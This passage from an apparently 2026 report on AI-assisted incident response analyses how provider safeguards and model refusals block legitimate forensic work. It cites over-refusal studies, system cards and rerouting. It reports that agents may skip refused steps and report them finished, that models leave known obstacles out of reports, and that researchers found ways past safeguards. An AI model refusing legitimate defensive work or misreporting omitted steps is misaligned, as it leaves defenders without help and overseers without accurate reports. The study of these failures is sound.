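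Two runs of the same model may miss the same things. When Wijk and colleagues asked a second analysis agent about the disguised code submission, it replied that the first agent might have *overstated* how concerning the episode was. A different model is a better choice for the second pass, and a person who knows the systems is probably better still.

The responder also needs a list of what nobody has examined. For the accounting firm, this list would include the logs of every machine except FILES01, the program that the scheduled task runs, the contents of clients.zip and any firewall entries that newer ones have overwritten. Saying that the intruder has "lost access" means that every way in is closed, so each item on the list is a reason not to say it yet.

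Wijk and colleagues also measured what their data was missing. They took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three of these in their first 285 or so transcripts (OpenAI later found six), so most of the attack was evidently missing. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, in which they located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They discovered the faked entries only at this stage. In their report, they also name three of their 12 searches whose results they hadn't had time to read in depth.

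The last check is a person's approval. In *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response*, Lemon (2026) has students approve or reject each of an agent's findings before it enters the case. A person can do this for a few dozen findings, but not for 17,613 separate actions. When there are too many to review, approval matters most before steps that are hard to reverse. If the firm wipes FILES01 before copying its disk, it loses the task's program and perhaps the archive. If it tells several hundred clients that their records are safe, it may have to write to them again to correct this.

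Human approval of a finding is a weak check if the approver can't follow the evidence. The analysis agents that Wijk and colleagues used produced well over 1,000 pages, and the researchers write that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents. A responder can reject a short claim with two log entries beside it much more easily than a fluent ten-page narrative.

After these checks, the sentence might become: "FILES01 sent 2.1 GB to an outside address at about 02:35 on 4 March, possibly including an archive named clients.zip. It contacted the same address on 5 March, after the password change, so the intruder may still have access." The new version is less satisfying to read, but it gives the firm a reason to check the scheduled task.

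### Whether reasoning traces help

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Hosted services usually hide this text, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Michelet and colleagues studied gpt-oss to find out how useful this text is as a shortcut for checking answers.

They ran gpt-oss-20b 60 times on four tasks: deciding whether a chat was relevant to a case, finding an attack in a laptop's command history, planning an investigation, and the USB timeline described above. Two runs hit the length limit without finishing. Evaluators scored the reasoning in the other runs for factual errors, faulty logic, missing premises and useless steps, and scored the answers separately. All scores range from 0 to 1.

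| Task | Quality of reasoning | Correctness of answer | Quality of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat relevance | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Command history | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Investigation plan | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| USB timeline | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Of the tasks Michelet and colleagues tested, the timeline task had the best reasoning but the worst justifications. Across all the runs, they found no clear relation between how good the reasoning was and how good the answer was, so a responder can't accept an answer just because the reasoning behind it looks careful.

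The traces were still useful for checking. In the timeline task, the model reasoned at length in its trace that the evidence supported neither yes nor no, then gave a definite answer without mentioning this doubt. Anyone who read the trace would have known to distrust the answer. In the command-history task, the trace included more of the logged commands than the answer did, which gave a reader more to look up. The medium reasoning setting was usually best, because the shortest produced too little text to help much and the longest produced a lot of repetition.

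Michelet and colleagues conclude that traces help people understand and validate answers, but their study only partly supports this. It did not compare investigators who had the traces with those who didn't, so the only evidence of a benefit is the evaluators' own judgement. Three evaluators divided the runs among themselves, so the study could not measure how far they would have agreed. The model was also small, and a larger one might do better on the two hard tasks.

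They also warn that a trace doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. The model generates the trace the same way it generates any other text, and a reader who forgets this may trust the answer too much. A trace works best as a list of things to look up in the logs.

### Evidence for courts and regulators

Michelet and colleagues advise against presenting a reasoning trace as the explanation for a finding, especially in court. Lee aims to make the model's role as small as possible in whatever reaches a judge. Protocol SIFT records the model version, the prompt, the tool the model ran and the tool's raw output. An opposing expert can then rerun the tool on a copy of the evidence without using the model.

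Rerunning the model is less useful, partly because identical output would not show that the answer was right. Michelet and colleagues could make gpt-oss give identical output every time by switching off the randomness in its text generation, but most of the repetitive loops and both of the unfinished runs occurred with that setting.

The SANS Institute has published two frameworks for using AI in this work. One follows the best practices of SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, and the other follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Both emphasise human accountability, validation of findings and the integrity of the evidence. They are professional guidance and have no legal force of their own. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains records from the other, among the questions that the Hugging Face attack left unresolved.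 A firm that saves every prompt and draft to keep a clear record may therefore have to give an opponent in a lawsuit a record of the model's mistakes.

A notice to customers or a regulator often can't wait for the investigation to finish. Hugging Face's first disclosure left the effect on customers and partners open, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the correct level of certainty for a first notice. The accounting firm could likewise report the transfer and the archive's name, and say that it has not yet confirmed the contents.

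## Why provider safeguards block forensic requests, and how often

Unlike a wrong answer, a blocked request gives the responder nothing to check against the logs. Hugging Face stopped using the hosted models it tried first because safeguards blocked its requests. Blocks also interrupted some of the staged investigations in SecRespond and SIABENCH.

### What each safeguard examines

Hosted models usually have several safeguards, which work from different information. Anthropic has described its own in some detail, so they make a useful example.

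One safeguard is in the model itself, which the provider trains to decline dangerous requests. The model refuses or helps based on what is in the conversation, and a refusal comes in the same form as any other answer.

Classifiers work separately from the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, screens all traffic and flags whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Classifiers also inspect answers, so a responder's innocent question could still lead to a block if the answer contains, for example, a decoded attack script.

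On most interfaces, a blocked request to a Fable model goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that this is far better than an outright refusal, which is probably true for most users. But Hugging Face's complaint covered Opus as well as Fable, so a responder can't count on Opus to answer.

Other safeguards apply after the model has responded. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and its other most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests. A provider that finds misuse can restrict or close the account. Reviewing requests together could in principle help a responder, because a whole investigation looks more like defence than any single request does. It could also flag the responder by mistake, since hundreds of requests full of attack commands in one afternoon are unusual for any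 customer.

Most wrong blocks in current Claude models probably come from the classifiers. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production safeguards on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the model refused none of them. The test covered 16 policy areas and was not specific to security, so it is only indirect evidence about forensic work.

### Why a log looks like an attack

Suppose the accounting firm's responder finds the program that the UpdateCheck task runs, gives it to a hosted model and asks what it does, how it stays on the machine and where it sends data. Someone who had bought the same program from a criminal could ask exactly the same questions. The responder has a contract with the firm and a right to examine FILES01, but neither the model nor the classifier can verify this.

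Most of the text in a forensic request comes from the intruder. The responder may write one line of instructions and attach several thousand lines of commands. To judge the request correctly, a classifier has to recognise that the user wants an explanation of the commands rather than help running them. This distinction is not always clear, because a model that decodes a payload may output working attack code, which an attacker could use as easily as a responder.

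After it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are supposed to separate:

- Prohibited uses include writing or debugging malware, command-and-control, and moving stolen data out of its owner's systems.
- High-risk dual-use requests include writing exploits, moving between machines and setting up persistence. Security professionals do all of this in authorised tests, so a legitimate request differs from a harmful one only in who is asking and with what permission.
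- Low-risk dual-use requests include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding software flaws that other models could also find.
- Benign uses include log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic does not intend the classifiers to block anything in the benign category, and says any such block is probably a false positive. By this list, Hugging Face's task was benign, but its log was full of command-and-control traces, payloads and stolen credentials, which are typical of requests in the prohibited and high-risk categories. The models refused much of the work but evidently not all of it, as one would expect if the outcome depended on each request's contents.

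### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. A classifier in effect scores each request, and the provider chooses the score above which requests are blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

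To illustrate the effect of such a margin, suppose that a provider receives 100,000 requests about security, 100 of them from attackers. A lenient setting catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or 999 requests. A strict setting catches 99 but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, or 4,995. The strict setting therefore stops nine more requests from attackers and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. This may be a reasonable choice if the model can find flaws that very few experts could, but much of the burden falls on defenders.

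It is hard to tell from Anthropic's own statements how large the margin is in practice. Its October announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". This is hard to reconcile with a list that puts log analysis and incident response among the benign uses. Perhaps Anthropic meant "cyber work" to cover mainly offensive testing, or perhaps it was more candid in the announcement about what users experience.

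Two practitioners' experience fits the second reading. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, O'Connor (2026) describes several weeks in which he and Thomas Roccia, a threat researcher formerly at Microsoft, worked with Fable. He says anything with a hint of cybersecurity sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some questions unrelated to security. They give no counts, and two people's impressions can't establish a rate, but both know the field well enough to recognise a harmless question.

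At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A responder can learn almost nothing from this figure about how often forensic requests are blocked, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. If 4% of sessions were about security, the safeguards could reroute every one of them and the average could still be below 5%.

Results from another field show how misleading an average can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

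### Why long jobs suffer most

A block rate that would hardly bother someone with one question can stop a long investigation. Suppose that a safeguard wrongly blocks each chunk of a log with probability *p*, independently of the other chunks. One chunk gets through with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* chunks get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one block is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

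Hugging Face's 17,613 recovered actions would make roughly 300 chunks of about 60 actions each. If each chunk independently has a 1% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 0.1% per chunk, the chance of at least one block is about 26%.

| Wrong blocks per chunk | 10 chunks | 300 chunks | 4,457 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
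| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 36% |

The last column is for AuditBench's log of 1,782,760 lines, divided into 400-line chunks. The provider would have to wrongly block fewer than about one chunk in 5,800 for a responder to have less than a 5% chance of any block over 300 chunks.

Losing even one chunk in 300 can matter, because the safeguard is most likely to block the chunk with the most attack commands, which may also be the one the responder most needs. If nobody notices that the chunk is missing, the finished timeline will look complete.

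The independence assumption is probably wrong for most real cases. All the chunks of one log come from the same intrusion, so if one contains a type of payload that the classifier blocks, others probably do too. Suppose 90% of investigations never trigger a block, and in the other 10% the classifier blocks each chunk with probability 10%. The average rate per chunk is still 1%, but only about 10% of investigations with 300 chunks now have any blocked, compared with 95% under independence. Each affected investigation has about 30 chunks blocked.

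For a given average block rate, clustering means that fewer investigations are affected, but those are affected much more severely. This seems closer to what happened at Hugging Face, which had to give up on the models rather than lose an occasional chunk. A responder also learns little from a successful trial on an old case, because the next intruder may have used something that the classifier treats differently. Retrying a blocked chunk may well produce the same result, because the text hasn't changed.

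An agent usually keeps earlier material in its conversation, and the classifier that Anthropic describes judges whole conversations. Commands that the agent read an hour ago may therefore contribute to a block on a harmless later step. Anthropic also weighted the classifier's training data towards long tasks by agents, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible. A long forensic job looks like one of these tasks, which might make a wrong block more likely, but that is a guess.

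### The Defensive Refusal Bias study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse real defenders. The researchers work at Scale AI, which provides training data and tests to AI developers. They used 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They counted every request as legitimate because the organisers had authorised the whole event.

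The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rate varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
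| Log analysis | 0% |

These refusals mostly came from the models themselves. Anthropic notes that even Opus 4.6, a much later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. The study is therefore better evidence about how training leads models to refuse than about the classifiers that responders face now.

#### How reliable the counts are

A program counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Some of its patterns were too broad for this subject. One matched "potentially malicious", but a helpful answer about securing a server might tell a student to remove potentially malicious files. This may have inflated the refusal rates, especially for hardening and malware analysis.

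Campbell and colleagues compared the program with three human judges on 200 answers. The program labelled 50% of them refusals and the judges 35%. The program and the judges agreed on 80% of the sample, so 35 of the 100 answers that the program flagged were not refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the 100 that it passed. Because the program also missed refusals, these results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds.

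The program flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset as refusals, so the 200 answers can't have been typical of it. If the same error rates applied to the full dataset, wrongly counted refusals and missed ones would nearly cancel out, and the true rate would also be about 12%. The overall figure may therefore be about right even though a third of the answers it counts are not refusals. The rates for single tasks are less reliable, because the errors may not cancel out within each task.

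#### Attack-related words

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they compared different requests rather than two wordings of the same request, so students who used these words may also have been asking for something riskier.

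The words also explain only a small part of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 5% of requests contained any of them, and that about seven out of eight refused requests contained none. The high refusal rate for system hardening also suggests that the words explain little. The researchers' sorting rules first put any request that mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach in another category, so the remaining hardening requests had comparatively little attack vocabulary.

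A further test suggests that the models respond to more than single words. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them by how often they rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an accepted one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used embeddings of the whole request scored 0.83.

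Campbell and colleagues take this as evidence that models react to how closely a request resembles harmful content, without reasoning about what the user intends. It is plausible that models react to this resemblance, but the evidence doesn't show that they fail to reason about intent, because a request's text also contains clues to the user's intent, which the embeddings would reflect too.

#### Statements of authorisation

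When students explained that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned in training that attackers often claim to be security researchers.

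Both explanations make sense. Anyone can claim to have permission, and if the claim reliably unlocked help, attackers would all make it and it would soon stop distinguishing them from defenders. Defenders need authorisation that the provider can check, which is the purpose of the verification programmes that several providers run.

The evidence that stating authorisation makes refusal more likely is thin. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they knew that a request would look suspicious, and models would then refuse those requests more often even if they ignored the statement. To test this, the researchers removed the statements and resubmitted the requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The published rates imply that this test involved fewer than 150 requests, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals. A model may also refuse a request once and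 answer it the next time, and the researchers don't report how many refusals would have disappeared if they had resubmitted the requests unchanged.

The highest refusal rate in the dataset is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only about ten requests, judging by the study's other rates. These requests contained both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation, and the models refused 50% of them.

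*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when students described damage that was already happening. That would help incident responders, but the paper gives no figure for the effect and says it disappeared when the request also contained attack-related words or a statement of authorisation.

#### What a refusal does to an agent

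A student who gets a refusal can try another approach or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might instead skip the step and report that it has finished. They tested only single requests, so this is a prediction, but a reasonable one, because agents in earlier studies often left out evidence without mentioning it. A responder can guard against such omissions by having ordinary code, not the agent, record every chunk that came back blocked or rerouted.

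### Why the study found no refusals for log analysis

The zero for log analysis seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience. Campbell attributes the result to log analysis involving little attack-related language. This is true of a log from an ordinary day, but not of one made up of an attacker's commands.

The sorting rules probably matter more. The researchers assigned each request to the first category whose keywords it contained, and log analysis came last of the eight. They therefore counted a student's request to search a log for malware as malware analysis, and a request to search one for signs of a breach as incident response. Requests that mentioned a password or a firewall also went to other categories. Log analysis included only log work that mentioned none of these things, such as a question about how to set up a log-search tool.

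Under these rules, a request to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from its logs would almost certainly have counted as malware analysis, vulnerability assessment or incident response. The models refused between 18.9% and 34.3% of requests in those categories. So the two findings are compatible, and these rates are a better guide to what a responder might have encountered in 2024 than the study's rate for log analysis.

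Longer jobs are also more likely to run into a refusal. If a model answers 100 log questions without refusing, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a job with 300 independent chunks would be practically certain to include at least one refusal. A student in a competition asks one question at a time and might never see one.

Finally, the two cases involved different safeguards. The students used models from 2024, when refusals came mostly from the models themselves. Hugging Face tried much more capable models in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic had added classifiers and, for Fable 5, widened the safety margin.

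### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has changed how much its Fable models block several times since June 2026.

| Version | Date | Change reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, relaunched | 1 July | More harmless coding and debugging requests blocked |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Far fewer wrong blocks on defensive work than Fable 5 |
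| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The July change followed a US government order that had led Anthropic to suspend the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives. Hugging Face began its investigation less than two weeks after the relaunch, so it may have used Fable when the model's safeguards were strictest.

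Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1 blocked purely defensive sessions, which another model had picked out from a sample of real traffic from two older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic names incident response and containment among the tasks that improved. However, it describes the result as being about defensive coding, and a sample of programmers fixing known flaws would contain very little that resembles an attacker's log. People whose forensic requests had failed on the older models may also have stopped sending them.

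*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest figures. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1 and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes the cybersecurity safeguards as strong, and requests they block still go to Opus 4.8.

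If the 60% reduction also applied to forensic work, the chance of a wrong block during a long job would fall by less than 60%. A wrong-block rate of 1% per chunk would fall to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one block in 300 independent chunks would fall from 95% to 70%. If the rate per chunk were 0.1% to begin with, that chance would fall from 26% to 11%.

The reduction may not apply to forensic requests, though. Anthropic ran the tests on its chat, coding and office-work products, where forensic logs are presumably rare. If most of the improvement came from ordinary programming questions that sounded like security questions, an incident responder might notice no difference. The figure also covers all blocks, both correct and mistaken, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are wrong.

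Rerouting a request is less disruptive than refusing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. When its safeguards diverted tasks to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The gap isn't a clean measure of the loss from rerouting, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A bigger problem for responders may be that two models end up reading different parts of the same log, with the weaker one reading the parts that look most like an attack.

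Anthropic's figures don't carry over to OpenAI or Google, which set their own rules and train their own classifiers. GPT-4o's refusal rate of 10.2% in the competition is two years out of date, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since the blocks reported in SIABENCH. Campbell and colleagues tested no Google model. A responder who plans to rely on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would learn more from submitting the complete log of an old intrusion than from any of these rates, though the log of the next intrusion may get a different result.

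## What providers test before release

Providers could run that kind of trial themselves before they release a model. With each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on what the company tested and found. The cards cover cybersecurity at length, but mostly how well a model can attack. OpenAI also measures some defensive work, but none of the tests it describes for GPT-6 Astra requires the model to work out from logs what an intruder did.

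### The tests in the system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the fullest list of pre-release tests. The table shows a selection, and its ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the last two tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks | 100% |
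| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in many programs into attacks | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, without their source code | 99.2%, given four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 solved at least once |

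Anthropic uses several of the same tests. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, and its card for Opus 5 adds CyScenarioBench. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in one test. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities too, but that work belongs before a break-in.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity as one of four areas in which a model could cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, Google now starts assessing some risks before a model reaches the level the company considers critical. These rules apply to dangerous capabilities, so a responder cannot learn from them how well Gemini 4 reads a log or how often its safeguards would interrupt the work.

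### Why attack tests come first

Companies use the results of attack tests to help decide whether and how to release a model. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, and strengthened the safeguards before the September release.

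Test results can also justify looser safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5 but relaxed a restriction on work with vulnerabilities in source code.

It is reasonable to test a model's ability to attack first. If a company underestimates that ability, people who have never used the model may be harmed. If it overestimates how well the model reads logs, the customer can at least check the answers. But this doesn't justify leaving out forensic tests, because a stalled investigation also harms people who never chose the model, such as the accounting firm's clients.

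### What ExploitGym measures

In each ExploitGym challenge, an agent gets a program with a known flaw, its source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to build a working attack and run it against a copy of the program on a separate target. It succeeds only if it runs its own code there and retrieves a freshly generated secret, and it gets no credit for partial progress. Another agent then checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

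The ExploitGym task is hard, but it differs from forensic work in two important ways. An agent attacking a program quickly finds out whether the attack worked and can try again if it didn't, but an agent that overlooks a scheduled task during an investigation gets no error message. ExploitGym also gives the agent the location of the flaw, while a responder may not know which machine to look at.

OpenAI runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers because the score would otherwise depend on both the model and the classifiers. Suppose that the classifiers stopped 90% of attempts. A model able to solve 42% of the challenges would then score about 4%, and might look safe enough to release without the classifiers that had produced the low score. (Switching them off has its own risks, as July showed. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout.)

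### The same model with safeguards on

A test without safeguards measures what the model could do, which may be very different from what the product will do for a responder. OpenAI reports that when GPT-6 Astra was asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with the looser ones that OpenAI gives approved defenders. The gap should be smaller for log analysis, which carries less risk than writing exploits, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

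The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested models' ability to attack. In its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models successfully attacked a realistic company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute had the cyber safeguards disabled and gives a similar warning that the results don't reflect public deployment.

Anthropic has published a more direct comparison. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so any large difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the loss to cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks were unrelated to security.

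The 5.1-point loss understates how often the safeguards intervened, because Opus 4.8 took over the diverted tasks and presumably solved some of them. If Mythos 5.1 would have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50%, the safeguards would have had to divert about 17% of all tasks to cause that loss.

Outside testers can miss when a classifier passes tasks to a different model. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought that Anthropic had made the model worse. paddo writes that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find the cause, a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who had published a score before then would have credited Fable with another model's answers. The policy blocks on GPT-5 in SIABENCH, by contrast, were visible.

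A product can also differ from the tested model in ways unrelated to blocking. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. If the same happened in normal use, responders would often be unable to check those summaries for doubts that the answer left out.

### Defensive work and wrong blocks

OpenAI tests whether its safeguards allow defensive work. With the looser safeguards, the model in the Astra card completed 100% of the tasks involving finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the same type of access for incident response and malware analysis, and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. But the other results discussed in the card are for writing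 exploits, simulated attacks and a set of advanced offensive requests. As OpenAI intended, Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced offensive requests, even with the looser safeguards.

SRE-Bench comes closest to forensic work. It tests the skill a responder would need to analyse the program behind the UpdateCheck task, and some of its challenges involve malware. Astra's high score of 99.2% counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. A responder with four different explanations of UpdateCheck would still have to find out which one was right.

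OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a test of honesty in its section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the card's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In an investigation, the obstacle might be an expired log or a chunk that a classifier blocked.

Measurements of wrongly blocked requests are scarcer. Anthropic's comparison of how often Fable 5.1 and other models blocked defensive sessions is useful, but it mainly covers coding. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests, but only for areas such as user wellbeing and political bias.

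OpenAI reports that Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biology requests, slightly fewer than the previous model did. OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation instead scores how safe the model's behaviour was, so a model that refused everything would presumably do very well. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may owe some of its high scores for resisting manipulation to a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

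SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, using some requests that it should refuse and some that it should answer. It refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also wrongly refused 4.7% of the second, up from 1%. Testing only the first group would have missed the increase in wrong refusals.

### A test for forensic work

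A useful test would start with logs from real intrusions whose timelines investigators have already established, mostly from evidence the model won't be given. It should keep the ordinary traffic around the attack and include some cases without a break-in.

Testers have to remove the secrets from a log without losing evidence. Each real password, name or key needs a fake of the same form, used everywhere the original appears. If the Logon ID in the Reed case became one number in line 2 and another in line 3, the best link in the log would disappear. Encoded data needs particular care, because a plain search of the Hugging Face log missed three-quarters of the secrets. The testers would have to decode each payload, replace the secrets and encode it again. Deleting the payloads would be easier but would also remove the text most likely to trigger a safeguard.

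The tester should then use the product as a customer gets it, with the normal interface, the safeguards on and any rerouting left in place. Running the same cases again with the safeguards off would show how many errors come from the model and how many from the safeguards. The account's history can also affect the results, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which rule out most of the dual-use requests it normally allows. When tested from a new account, the product might pass the first case but fail the tenth, after the account has sent attack commands all day.

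The test needs separate scores for accuracy, blocked requests and lost time, because a responder who sees only one of them could be misled. Suppose an intrusion has 50 steps spread over 300 chunks of log, and the model finds 90% of the steps in whatever it reads. With safeguards off, it finds 45. With safeguards on, the product blocks nine chunks containing ten steps, and the model finds 36 of the other 40. Only 3% of the chunks were blocked, and accuracy on the rest is still 90%, but the finished timeline contains 72% of the steps.

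The tester should count refusals, classifier blocks and reroutings separately as blocked requests, and check whether the model's report mentions what is missing. The tester could measure lost time from each block until a person or another model finishes the blocked piece.

Providers should also count the investigations affected, because blocks probably cluster within particular investigations. If 20 cases ran without any block, the true share of affected cases could still be about one in seven. Twenty cases is a small start, but it would be enough to reveal a problem as severe as Hugging Face's.

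### What providers might object to

Computing costs would be low. Hugging Face's log was estimated earlier at 2.1 million tokens, so an agent that read a log of that size ten times would use 21 million. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so 20 such cases would cost about $3,400 for input, plus the cost of the model's output. For comparison, one part of OpenAI's automated search for ways past Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Expert time would cost far more, because people have to settle the timelines, disguise the secrets and grade the reports. They could reuse most of that work for the next model.

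The test would also fit into the weeks before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the same model with several sets of safeguards, including the full set for the finished product. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version rarely refused certain dangerous requests when the classifiers were off, and OpenAI corrected this. A forensic test could find just as early that a model refuses legitimate requests to analyse security logs.

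Confidentiality is a harder problem. Victims of intrusions have little reason to share logs that might embarrass them or expose their customers, and anonymising the logs cannot remove all of that risk. A government body such as the AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might persuade some victims to share them. But anyone who tests a hosted product has to send the logs to its provider, which could then tune its safeguards to those cases, so the organiser of the test would need a steady supply of new ones. Staged intrusions based on real patterns would be easier to share and replace, but somewhat less realistic.

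Providers could also reasonably worry that a published report would help attackers get past the filters. If it showed that a product blocked a request to explain a payload but answered the same request when it looked like log analysis, attackers would know to disguise their requests as log analysis. The public version should therefore give rates for broad kinds of work, and only the provider should see the individual requests. OpenAI already does something similar by publishing completion rates for exploit writing and keeping a more detailed safeguards report private.

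A provider could improve its forensic score by letting through anything that resembles a log, including an attacker's own malware. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use", and no test can change that. SecureBio's paired scores are the best available check. If wrong blocks fall and the product still stops the same share of harmful requests, the safeguard has improved, but if that share also falls, the provider has only loosened its threshold for blocking.

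## Verified access for defenders, and the dispute over how wide it should be

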